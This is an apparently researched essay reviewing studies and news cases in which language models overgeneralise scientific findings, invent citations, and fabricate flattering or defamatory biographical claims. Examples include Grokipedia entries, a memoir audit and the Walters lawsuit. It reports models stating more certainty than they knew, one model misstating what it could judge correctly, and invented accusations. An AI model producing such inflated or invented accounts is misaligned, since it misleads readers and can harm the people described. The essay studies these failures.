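where p is the share of texts with a generalized conclusion. Ratios of odds can sound more dramatic than the shares behind them. LLaMA 3.3 70B's ratio of 39 is an example. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion, and so did 89 of the model's summaries. That is about four and a half times as many, but the odds rose from 0.25 to 8.1, which is a 32-fold increase. The published figure comes from a statistical model that also takes other differences into account.

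The next table shows how often each model broadened the conclusion of a restricted abstract or narrowed that of a generalized one, the only two changes possible. The six newer models summarised only the medical abstracts, so their rates are out of 80 for broadening and 20 for narrowing.

| Model, simple request | Restricted abstracts broadened | Generalized abstracts narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 of 92 (25%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |
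| GPT-4 Turbo | 41 of 92 (45%) | 8 of 108 (7%) |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 43 of 92 (47%) | 17 of 108 (16%) |
| Claude 2 | 10 of 92 (11%) | 13 of 108 (12%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

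Most of the models were far more likely to broaden a conclusion that could be broadened than to narrow one that could be narrowed. Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about equally likely to do either. If we count a broadened conclusion as an error in the finding's favour, the lean for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is (14 − 3) / 17 = +0.65, but nearly all of that is because it had four times as many chances to broaden as to narrow.

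Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to be worse, which is true of ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, but the trend is uneven. On the same medical abstracts, 50% of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries had generalized conclusions, compared with 65% for ChatGPT-4o and 41% for the later ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But 40% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had generalized conclusions, twice the share in the abstracts, and a test on only 100 abstracts could easily have missed a moderate effect.

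The results depended heavily on the kind of journal. A generalized conclusion already appeared in 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, which left little to broaden, but in only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts. Overall, 33 more of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries were generalized than of the original abstracts, and medical abstracts accounted for 30 of the 33.

Medical journals often prefer the past tense, and their abstracts tend to state exactly whom a trial covered. The models may instead have followed the conventions people use when writing about science in general, which are wrong for these sources.

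### Temperature and requests for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7, so they suggest using 0 for important work. But *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment on rewriting in which models distorted the certainty of a text more when they always chose the most likely next word, as they do at temperature 0. Mainly, they increased it. The two results can both be right, because the later experiment used other models and measured how certain single sentences sounded, but a low temperature isn't a dependable remedy.

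A prompt telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's share of generalized conclusions rose from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its share fell from 31% to 24%. Telling models to work step by step made no significant difference overall.

Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. Length is another possible explanation. A text counted as generalized if it contained at least one broad claim, so if asking for accuracy led to longer summaries, they had more chances to contain one.

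### Expert summaries of the same articles

If models broaden conclusions because summaries usually do, summaries written by people should broaden them too. Peters and Chin-Yee tested this with 100 full articles on clinical studies, each with a summary by a medical expert in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. GPT-4 Turbo (also tested as ChatGPT-4), ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same articles.

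The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Their odds of a generalized conclusion were about 1.35 times the articles' odds, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.4 based on the published standard error, so experts may broaden conclusions a little. The models' summaries had 6.72 times the articles' odds, with an interval of 4.22 to 10.71. In a direct comparison, the models' odds were 4.85 times the experts'.

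The odds were about 17 times the experts' for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times for DeepSeek. They were only about twice the experts' for GPT-4 Turbo used without the ChatGPT website, and that difference does not meet the stricter significance threshold that Peters and Chin-Yee set for multiple tests.

This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the genre explanation. The models wrote in a recognised genre about the same articles as skilled human writers, but with much less restraint. Copying expert summaries faithfully would have made the models more careful.

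One reply is that the models copied other kinds of writing. *Journal Watch* is a small part of what people write about medicine, and its readers are doctors who would notice an overstatement. Press releases, by contrast, tended to sensationalise the research they announced in several studies cited in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025). Textbook conventions could also produce the same wording. Textbooks state settled knowledge in the present tense, without sample sizes, and a model that wrote up one new trial in that style would make its result sound settled too.

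Utrecht University announced the study under the title *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, which itself turns past tests of ten models into a present-tense claim about chatbots in general. In the announcement, Chin-Yee suggests that models may learn to generalise this way from their training texts. Peters objects that many of the original articles did not contain these generalisations.

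Human summaries for the public may also be a looser standard than those for doctors. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* scored model-written scientific summaries of cancer research as 88.9% faithful, against 61.6% for plain-language summaries by experts. It scored only ten model summaries, and the human ones came from a different collection. Plain-language writers also tend to add background, which a strict checker may count as unsupported. This comparison doesn't overturn the result from *Journal Watch*, but it shows that whether models do better or worse than people depends heavily on who wrote the human summaries and for which readers.

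The reply makes the genre explanation harder to test, because almost any result will fit if we can wait until we've seen the models' errors and then pick the human genre that best matches them. Peters and Chin-Yee did not ask the models to write as a press office or a medical digest, so we can't tell from their study whether the breadth of the models' claims changes with the genre requested.

Belem and colleagues changed only the genre, keeping the facts and the asker the same. They gave five models 397 single-sentence findings and asked for a paraphrase of each, then for a version in the style of *The New York Times*. Another model judged whether the certainty had changed. Every model distorted certainty more often in the newspaper style. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate rose from 48.1% to 74.8%, and Gemini 3.1's from 60.2% to 75.3%. Both models tended to adopt phrases from science journalism, such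 as "Researchers have", and stronger verbs, such as "discovered".

However, those rates include both increases and decreases in certainty. Across the rewriting tasks, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, a lean of about +0.2 to +0.33. The published rates for newspaper style don't show whether that style increased the lean or only the number of distortions. Writing for the public also didn't always increase distortion. When the models simplified radiology findings for patients, four of the five distorted certainty less than when they paraphrased the findings.

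### Does a broad summary contain an error?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that a mismatch between genres explains part of the original result. An abstract is among the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper. Readers expect a summary to explain what the results mean, as a discussion section does, and discussion sections routinely generalise. A summary's departure from the abstract may therefore be a reasonable inference.

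Grawitch is right that a broadened conclusion need not be false. Coffee may well have no effect on early heartbeats, and a summary that changes the source's "did not" to "does not" would then be correct, even though the source doesn't support the broader claim. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they did not assess whether the broader claims were justified.

But the comparison with *Journal Watch* used whole articles, including their discussions, and the models' claims still went well beyond those in the articles. Discussion sections may also not be so bold. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had one model rate how strongly papers expressed their main result. In some fields, it usually rated the abstract as stronger than the discussion. A model that reads only the abstract could therefore express too much certainty even if it doesn't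 exaggerate what it read.

### How people and models read general claims

Scientists use statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" without specifying how many people or which ones. Linguists call these generics. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models and people interpret them alike. The study presented 18 research conclusions, each in a generic, a past-tense and a hedged version. The readers were 192 laypeople, 240 people with advanced degrees, and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which each answered 50 times. All the readers used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was.

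| Group | Generics: how widely they apply, compared with laypeople | Generics: credibility, compared with laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The models rated generics as more credible than laypeople did, and researchers in the relevant fields rated them as less credible. A full point on a five-point scale is a large difference. The models' ratings may sometimes have been right, since DeepSeek often justified its ratings by mentioning other research on the topic, and statins do reduce cardiovascular events.

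The final question was which wording would best report a statistically significant finding about a treatment. Of the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% preferred the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version in 52% of its answers. One reason it gave was that hedging "can dilute the message".

DeepSeek doesn't fit this apparent explanation for broad summaries. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the bare version only 4% of the time, although an earlier DeepSeek model had been among the broadest summarisers of full articles. A model's stated preference for cautious wording may not reliably predict what it writes. Also, the researchers asked for ratings of ready-made sentences, and a model could rate generics highly without tending to write them.

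### Tests of newer models

Studies of the models of 2026 used different methods from the 2025 experiment, so none repeats it exactly. The closest is an informal test by Grawitch, who gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the original three requests, with the 2025 paper itself as the text to summarise. The generalisations did not reliably appear, but Grawitch calls this an anecdote, and a single article can't show much.

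*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies systems that search for documents and write a report with citations. In the paper, a conclusion is "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole supports only a weaker or narrower one. To detect this, one program searches the cited documents for support and another searches for limits and contradictions. A judge then scores the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more means it is materially overstated.

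All seven systems overstated at least a fifth of their conclusions on every set of questions. The rates were 25–27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude models overstated the least in the 2025 study, but here they did worse than OpenAI's models. A model family's good record at summarising single abstracts may not carry over to writing reports from many sources.

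Some of the overstatement may come from careless reading. One system, GPT-5.6 Luna, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. The five-point scale measures only overstatement, so it can't show how often these reports were too cautious.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested whether models understate existing research as well as whether they overstate it. It used 40 questions from newly accepted papers that earlier research had not answered. When asked to judge whether the questions were unstudied, GPT-6 Astra was right 98% of the time. In ordinary answers, however, it plainly said they were unstudied only 8% of the time, and it tended to overstate what related papers had established. When given papers that did answer a question, models correctly identified it as studied in 88–100% of ordinary answers. The errors therefore mostly make knowledge look more complete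 than it is.

This result also counts against ignorance as the main cause, because the model could judge the literature correctly and still write a misleading account of it. More capable models judged more accurately but had larger gaps between what they could judge and what they reported. An answer about research usually describes what researchers have found, and "nobody has studied this" leaves little to describe. Genre conventions could therefore lead a model to avoid that sentence, but so could training to please users.

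Overconfidence can also increase with repeated paraphrasing. When Belem and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Haiku paraphrase medical sentences repeatedly, certainty had increased in 20% of them after one round and in 40% after five. Published writing may be changing too. *SciZoom* (2026) reports a 22.8% fall in hedging in machine-learning abstracts since language models came into use.

### Requests framed as documentation

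Confident statements are also the convention in software documentation, and a programming experiment suggests that mentioning documentation can lead models to invent more. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 requests that no honest answer could fulfil. Some asked for a mathematically impossible algorithm, and others asked the model to use a software package that did not exist. They put each request into one of ten everyday framings and gave it to 17 models.

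When the request began "For our internal docs", the models fabricated an answer 64% of the time. The rate was 44% when the request was a casual question and 43% when it came from someone learning the language. The gap between the documentation framing and the two question framings was 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 34.

The effect may not be specific to documentation. Requests about modernising a service had a rate of 63%, and those that began "Here's a task" had 61%. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models fabricate more when the work sounds routine and already approved. Each request appeared in only one framing, so differences between the requests could explain some of the gap. But the order of the framings stayed the same after an adjustment for the type of request.

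These figures are error rates, and the experiment couldn't have detected a change in the direction of the errors. Every request asked for something impossible or missing, so every fabrication presented it as real. The framing could change only how often the model fabricated. A comparable test of direction would need facts that a model could distort either way, such as the known strengths and faults of a software tool. If the model hid the faults when writing documentation and exaggerated them when writing a bug report, the genre would be changing the direction of its errors.

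The fabricated answers do show how a genre's standard parts can be filled with invented details. When asked about a nonexistent package called dotenv-vault-lite, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote an installation command, a list of options and a security tip, all of which a reader expects in documentation. gpt-oss 120B supported a false claim about computer memory with an invented quotation from an Intel manual, where a technical writer would cite an authority.

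### Invented references in official and consulting reports

Consulting and government reports also need to cite authorities. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed references to works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a real law professor. The report also supported a statement about the law with an invented quotation from a judge. The corrected version disclosed the use of an OpenAI model.

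Rudge pointed out that the corrected report sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not come from any particular source. The invented sources made the consultants' findings look better supported, but they flattered nobody in the government, because the review criticized the welfare system.

A similar problem appeared in the US government's *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health, published in May 2025. The news site NOTUS found seven references to studies that did not seem to exist. The report cited some of them as evidence that doctors overprescribe medicine to children, such as steroids for mild asthma, and that advertising encourages the use of psychiatric drugs. The White House blamed formatting errors. *The Washington Post* found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the references, so someone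 probably used it, but the traces do not show that it invented all seven.

In November 2025 The Independent, a news site in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, reported false citations in a health staffing plan that Deloitte had written for the province. The plan cited nonexistent papers as evidence on matters such as cost-effectiveness. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations.

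In all three cases the inventions made a claim look more certain, whether or not the claim was favourable to anyone. This is only weak evidence for the prediction about reports, because references nearly always support the sentence they follow. If a consultant writes a conclusion and then asks a model for a source, the consultant has already decided what the source should support, and the model only supplies a plausible title. We would learn more by giving a model a set of real studies with mixed results and having it write the whole report. A reader could then check whether any studies it invented agreed with the majority, the minority or the client.

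## Audits of biographies and memoirs written by models

People who ask a model for a biography often supply only a name, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training or can find on the web. Nobody can then compare the text with a fixed set of facts, which is how Takano checked résumés. The subject can still check it, and may be the only person who can if they are little known.

### The first ChatGPT biographies

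The earliest examples are now mostly of historical interest. Harrison Dupré's article for the news site Futurism, *When ChatGPT Writes Bios for People, They’re Littered With Fabrications*, collected biographies written by an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly described Futurism's managing editor, Jon Christian, as a journalist who covers technology and science, but added several awards he hadn't won and a teaching post at Columbia University. It gave Harrison Dupré an education in physics and computer science at MIT, "several influential books" and a place on the Forbes "30 under 30" list.

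A biography of the economist Gary Smith written by a language model credited him with consulting work for the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations, and with a 2010 award from Claremont Graduate University. Smith said the only true statement in the biography was that he was a professor at Pomona College.

All of these false claims make someone look better, but the article is a collection of amusing errors, and the humour comes from ChatGPT inventing prizes. A wrong home town would hardly have been worth printing. Suppose ChatGPT invented prizes and wrong dates equally often, and journalists were 20 times as likely to print a false prize. Then 20 of every 21 of these printed errors would be prizes. Such selection explains the lack of dull errors better than the lack of damaging ones, since a false accusation of theft would have made an even better story. The cases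 show that early ChatGPT could invent honours for ordinary professionals, but not how often it did.

What chatbots invent also depends on the question. For Futurism's *Down the AI-sle*, reporters asked chatbots whom various people had married. The answers included a fictitious husband called Bill for the site's art director and, for the contributor Frank Landymore, an Austrian composer with the same surname. Neither marriage is especially flattering. But when ChatGPT went beyond the question and wrote a full biography of another contributor, it described him as a professor with a memoir and several poetry collections.

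Some early chatbots avoided the problem by declining to write certain biographies. The computer scientist Daniel Russell reported that Google's Bard would write biographies only of very well-known people, and that it replied that it didn't have enough information about him. Even its biography of the prominent technology reporter Kara Swisher got several details wrong.

### One researcher's life in 33 versions

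A better test counts every error, including the mundane ones. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) did this for biographies of himself. He is a software researcher who isn't widely known and has no known namesakes, so a wrong detail can't belong to another Martin Monperrus. He gave each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus", used its least random setting where possible, and checked every statement himself.

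The paper's abstract mentions 29 models, but its full table lists 33. Thirteen of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no false statements. The other 20 made at least 96 in total, ranging from one by Gemini 2.5 Pro to ten or more by gpt-oss-20b, with Grok 4 making nine. Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o mini made no false statements, while the much later Gemini 3 Pro made four.

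These error counts are not adjusted for length. The longest biography, by gpt-oss-20b, was about eight times as long as the shortest, by GPT-5 nano, which had no errors. The counts also exclude omissions, so a model could leave out a real award without adding to its count.

Monperrus groups the errors by topic and doesn't say which ones flatter him, but he prints enough of them to sort them roughly. The table counts each false claim once, however many models made it.

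| False claim about Monperrus | Different claims | Effect on his reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Awards and grants he never received | 3 | Favourable |
| Software tools he didn't create | 6 | Favourable |
| Wrong place of study or work | 13 | Mostly neutral |
| Invented name for his research group | 5 | Neutral |
| Wrong thesis topic, supervisor or year of doctorate | 7 | Neutral |
| Wrong birth year, a hobby he doesn't have, or a garbled name for a tool he did create | 3 | Neutral |

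Nine of the 37 false claims are favourable and none is clearly unfavourable, so the lean is +1, the highest possible. Some readers might also count a few of the universities as favourable, since McGill or EPFL in Switzerland could look like a step up, but that wouldn't change the lean. The lean leaves out neutral claims, which make up about three-quarters of the total.

No answer for the year of his doctorate is more impressive than another, and the models erred in both directions. The true year is 2008, but three models gave 2007 and two gave 2009. By contrast, all the errors about awards added one. Three models called him a laureate of the European Research Council, which funds leading researchers. Two also credited him with GenProg, a program-repair tool that others created. These are typical achievements for a successful professor in his field. Biographies seldom mention rejected grant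 applications, so they have no obvious place for an invented failure.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that at least 146,932 nonexistent references appeared in the scientific literature in 2025, and finds that these too disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent.

Models that search the web may invent less about people with good websites. Bownds (2026), a retired professor, asked five models about himself. Grok and Gemini drew on his own site and another page, and both gave the correct year he retired. ChatGPT gave his birth date, birthplace and Harvard degrees, apparently from its training data. One of the others returned very little, which Bownds thought was arguably the most honest response.

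### Life stories in Grokipedia

Web sources don't prevent flattering errors, however. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, with entries written and sourced by the company's model Grok. In *i do not have secret children*, the novelist and translator Sue Burke (2026) checked the 4,500-word entry on herself, which credited her with a translation prize she never won. She followed the footnote to a magazine page that mentioned both her name and the prize, which probably explains the mistake. The entry also praised her "earned accolades" and "growing reputation in the field".

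Her other examples are more mixed. The entry dated her move to Texas about two decades too early, which is neutral. It correctly credited her with more than 40 published short stories in one place, but with only about 25 in another, which undersells her. She listed only a few of the errors, so they don't give a rate.

In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, the reporter Charlie Savage (2026) describes a much sharper change of direction within a single entry, the one about him. The basic facts of his life were accurate, down to the honours he received with his degree, but Grok invented articles and disputes for a "Controversies and Criticism" section. In 2020 Savage had criticised a series in *National Review*, and its author conceded the main point. Grokipedia instead reported that *National Review* had criticised Savage. Grok similarly reversed a dispute with the *Washington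 Examiner*, in which Savage had demanded a correction.

This is close to the comparison needed to test the genre explanation, because the model and the person stayed the same while the expected contents changed. But Savage offers another explanation, that Grok was straining to include politically conservative criticism, and the invented material was all political. In a follow-up, *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026), Savage reports that Grok later removed most of the invented material.

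A less political entry suggests that a section's heading may matter too. *Don't Trust Grokipedia!!*, by a researcher who has spent fifteen years on the life of David Crockett Graham, examines the entry on Graham, an American who worked in Sichuan and studied the Qiang people. The entry's "Criticisms and Alternative Viewpoints" section implied that a colleague, Daniel Dye, disagreed with Graham broadly, but the sources show only that they disagreed about where the Qiang came from. American party politics can hardly explain this small exaggeration.

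*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared 1,394 Grokipedia articles about members of governments with their human-written Wikipedia counterparts. Four models, including Grok, rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). They rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased. In both encyclopedias, the bias they found was more often favourable than unfavourable.

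Grokipedia portrayed a politician with average views 0.165 points more favourably than Wikipedia did. But the politician's views mattered at least as much. A politician whose party was one standard deviation further to the economic right scored 0.22 points higher in Grokipedia, and one whose party was one standard deviation more supportive of LGBT equality scored about 0.1 points lower. A general preference for praising the subject wouldn't produce these differences.

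These ratings measure tone, and Vlahos and colleagues did not check whether the statements were true. All the raters were models, and they differed greatly in strictness. Claude rated 25% of all the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral.

### A memoir with an anecdote for every day

A memoir needs scenes, while an encyclopedia entry can just list the facts of a career. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) examined 366 first-person entries about her life, one for each day of a leap year. She had drafted them in 2025 for a gift book, mostly with OpenAI's models in ChatGPT. The entries averaged 543 words, and each combined an anecdote with a lesson. The documented inputs were a template, two sample entries containing some personal facts, and a quotation for the day. They did not include her memoirs or other records.

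In July 2026, AI agents using Claude compared the main scene in each entry with two memoirs, her published writing, transcripts of her talks and other records. They gave each scene one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records confirm the scene | 12 (3.3%) |
| Weak | A real person or setting, but an unsupported scene | 227 (62.0%) |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records to anchor the scene | 108 (29.5%) |
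| Contradicted | The records disprove a claim | 19 (5.2%) |

96.7% of the entries failed verification, though some of the unsupported scenes may resemble real events. Renze calls only the 19 contradicted entries "fabricated". The number of false scenes is probably far higher, because the models had no information about most of what they described.

A model assigned the labels, and Renze gave four written rulings on facts that only she could settle. Two other model raters each checked a sample of 60 entries. They agreed with the original audit in 95% and 98% of cases on whether a scene was verified. Because almost every entry failed, a rater who rejected them all without reading them would have agreed about as often. When choosing among all four labels, the raters agreed with the audit in 63% and 82% of cases. Most of the disagreement involved the "weak" label, because the instructions never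 defined what counts as a real setting.

A more basic problem is that the template called for a story. A model that had a quotation about patience but no record of when Renze was patient could write a personal anecdote only by inventing one. It could instead have left a blank or asked her for a memory, but the near-total failure rate is due to the request at least as much as to the models.

Newer models did no better, for the same reason. Renze repeated the task for 60 of the days with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, using the template, sample entries and quotations. Raters who didn't know which model had written each scene verified one of the 60 originals and none of the 60 scenes from either newer model.

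When GPT-5.4 also received extracts from Renze's records and an instruction to use only supported material, the raters verified 10 of 60 scenes, a clear improvement, though most entries still failed. The extracts may not have helped much, because a program chose six short passages that shared words with the day's quotation, and a passage containing the word "patience" isn't necessarily about a memorable event. The model was also instructed to admit when it didn't know something, but the raters had to mark any entry with nothing checkable as "unverified", so an entry that admitted ignorance would have counted as a failure, just as an invented scene would.

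### A flattering error or a useful one?

Renze also looked for false claims that recurred across the book, listing nine themes and using a keyword search to count the entries that touched on each.

| Recurring theme | Entries flagged | Does it flatter her? |
|---|---|---|
| A bigger role at the software company Evernote | 5 | Yes |
| Sailing across oceans | 4 | Yes |
| Giving a conference keynote on the ice in Antarctica | 3 | Yes |
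| A serious car accident in adulthood | 5 | No |
| A false history of medical treatment | 4 | No |
| Children she doesn't have | 5 | No |
| Named people who don't exist | 2 | No |
| The wrong occasion for her first keynote | 3 | Unclear |
| Her education | 3 | Not an error, as Renze later confirmed |

The counts are upper limits, because a keyword can appear in an entry that makes no false claim. One of the five entries flagged for the car accident describes a crash when Renze was a teenager, which the audit verified. None of the five flagged for the Evernote role is among the 19 contradicted entries. The table therefore shows what kinds of errors recurred, but it does not reliably show which was most common.

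The inflated job is the sort of error that people put in CVs. The car accident would be out of place there, but it gives an inspirational anecdote the setback it requires. In one contradicted entry, Renze lies in a hospital bed, unsure whether she will walk again. In another, a decade of trying to be liked ends when a car hits her, and she comes out "sharper".

A flattering error makes readers think better of the subject. An error that suits the story supplies something the plot needs, such as an obstacle or a turning point, and may not change the subject's reputation. Some errors do both. In one entry, Renze's boat starts taking on water and she takes the wheel, which gives the story a crisis and makes her look brave.

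Grokipedia has errors of the second kind too. According to Burke, its entry on her said that freelance jobs had refined her style, when she got those jobs because she already had the skills. The false version makes her career a neater story but gives her slightly less credit. She describes her life as somewhat random, without a master plan.

According to the entry on Graham, he was born into a poor farming family, but his father was a successful farmer and stonemason with substantial land. The family's hardship came later, when disease killed their livestock, a flood covered their fields, tuberculosis killed his mother and typhoid killed several of his siblings. The entry replaced this history with a familiar opening for a life story, childhood poverty followed by achievement. It also included a boyhood habit of collecting specimens, which would suit a future scholar but which he never mentions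 in his own writing.

The distinction makes a large difference to the measured lean. The 19 contradicted entries in Renze's audit are the best ones to sort, since the records disprove something in each. Going by the one-line descriptions she published, about five flatter her, seven give her an injury, an illness, a fear or a failing, and seven do neither. If all seven of the second group count as unfavourable, the lean is

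(5 − 7) / (5 + 7) = −0.2

But an accident doesn't make its victim look bad. If misfortunes and fears count as neutral, perhaps only one entry is plainly unfavourable, the one in which she leaves "Learn Spanish" on a to-do list for three years and never tries. The lean is then (5 − 1) / (5 + 1), or about +0.7. Neither number is reliable with so few entries and such short descriptions, but the difference between them shows that a researcher has to decide how to score misfortune before counting.

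An audit's result also depends on whether it scores sentences or whole anecdotes. For example, a model writing a memoir entry about perseverance for Ruth Calder, the invented chemistry teacher, might say that she nearly resigned in her second year after losing control of a class, then stayed and became the teacher she is today. Scoring by sentence would count one unflattering invention and one flattering one, but the anecdote as a whole is flattering because the near-resignation makes her decision to stay more admirable.

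### Imaginary people with pleasant lives

Descriptions of imaginary people give some idea of what models add when no one's reputation is at stake. Companies and social scientists use these descriptions, called personas, to simulate how a population might answer a survey. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues had six open models produce about a million personas.

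The personas came in four versions, with progressively more material from the model. The first had only an age, sex, race and state, drawn from US census data. For the second, the model chose an income, an occupation and similar details, mostly from fixed lists. The third added open-ended items such as habits, values and political views. The fourth was a free description in prose. The prompts asked for realistic and diverse people, and the one for the prose version also asked for vivid detail, but none asked for happy people.

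The personas became more positive as the models supplied more detail, when scored by a program that rates text as positive or negative. The prose descriptions were significantly more positive than the rest. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common in them, while terms for hardship and social difficulty were absent.

Part of the increase probably comes from the change of format. A form that lists an age, a state and an occupation has few words with an emotional tone, so it scores near zero however grim the life it describes. But the change of format can't explain why the scores rose rather than fell, because prose could just as easily have made them more negative.

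Li and colleagues show a tilt toward the positive, but they don't measure error. Each persona describes an imaginary person, so it can't be false on its own. A thousand imaginary Floridians with no debts, divorces or illnesses would still misrepresent Florida, and one could test for that by comparing the personas with official statistics. The tilt may also affect simulations that use the personas. In a simulation of the 2024 presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, every state voted Democratic when the voters were prose personas, and Li and colleagues think the positive, emotional descriptions help to explain such results.

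A later study, *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), compared personas with real people, using their answers rather than their life stories. It scored the words in each answer for how happy they sound, and the personas averaged 5.99, compared with 5.60 for the people. The personas used words such as "harmony" and "support" more often, and words such as "failure" and "corruption" less often.

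Personas don't recommend a candidate and usually aren't written to please the person asking, so their cheerfulness is hard to attribute to the conventions of praise in letters and CVs. It looks more like a general tendency. Yet Renze's entries, which also came from models with little information, contained a car crash, chemotherapy and months of dread. This is only a loose comparison because the models and prompts were different, but it suggests that the tendency weakens when a text needs something to go wrong. A researcher could check by asking one model for a persona and then an inspirational anecdote about the same imaginary person, and counting the misfortunes in each.

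## Cases in which models invented damaging claims about people

Models have also falsely accused real people of embezzlement, bribery and murder. These cases are the best evidence against the idea that false claims lean toward flattery. Whether they are evidence against an effect of genre depends on the prompt. If errors follow genre, false claims added to a summary of the accusations in a lawsuit should make someone look worse, because such summaries describe alleged wrongdoing. A false and damaging answer to "who is this person?" is much harder to explain by genre.

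The table lists seven disputes. Most of the legal positions come from 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese news round-up current to 15 November 2026.

| Subject | Request | Damaging claim | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters, US radio host | A summary of the accusations in a lawsuit | He embezzled money from a gun-rights foundation | OpenAI won in May 2025; no reported appeal |
| Wolf River Electric, US solar company | The company's name plus "lawsuit" | The state attorney general had sued it | Back in a Minnesota state court; no reported ruling on the merits |
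| Verlagshaus24 and GeraMond, German publishers | The publisher's name plus "scam" | Dubious business practices | A Munich court ruled against Google, which plans to appeal |
| James Keene, US author | His net worth, in one search | He is a criminal, serving life for murder | Part of his suit against Google is going ahead |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen, Norwegian citizen | "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" | He murdered two of his sons | Complaint pending with the Irish data-protection regulator |
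| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | Unclear | He went to prison for bribery | He threatened to sue OpenAI but never did |
| Robby Starbuck, US activist | Unclear | He joined the 2021 Capitol riot (Meta's model); he committed sexual assault (Google's models) | Meta settled in August 2025; the suit against Google continues |

News accounts of the Hood and Starbuck cases focus on the models' answers and leave the users' questions unclear, so neither case helps much in showing whether the false claims followed accusing requests or neutral ones. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Starbuck's suit, but it has not yet decided whether Google is liable.

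### An invented lawsuit

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. According to the chat log described in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), Riehl first pasted sections of the lawsuit into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. The judge also found these summaries accurate.

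Riehl then started a new conversation, gave only a web address and asked for a list of the "different accusations or complaint against the defendant". ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open the link. When he entered the address again, ChatGPT described a lawsuit about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer, whom it did not name. When he tried once more, it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a broadcaster who had never been the treasurer.

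ChatGPT therefore invented the crime before it named a culprit. It had only a request for accusations and a web address containing the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint", so the accusation is very unlikely to have come from something the model had learned about Walters. The model supplied both the wrong and the wrongdoer that a lawsuit needs.

ChatGPT also supplied other elements of the genre. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), it added that Walters had spent the foundation's money on himself and manipulated bank statements to hide it. It also produced the full text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a case that does not exist.

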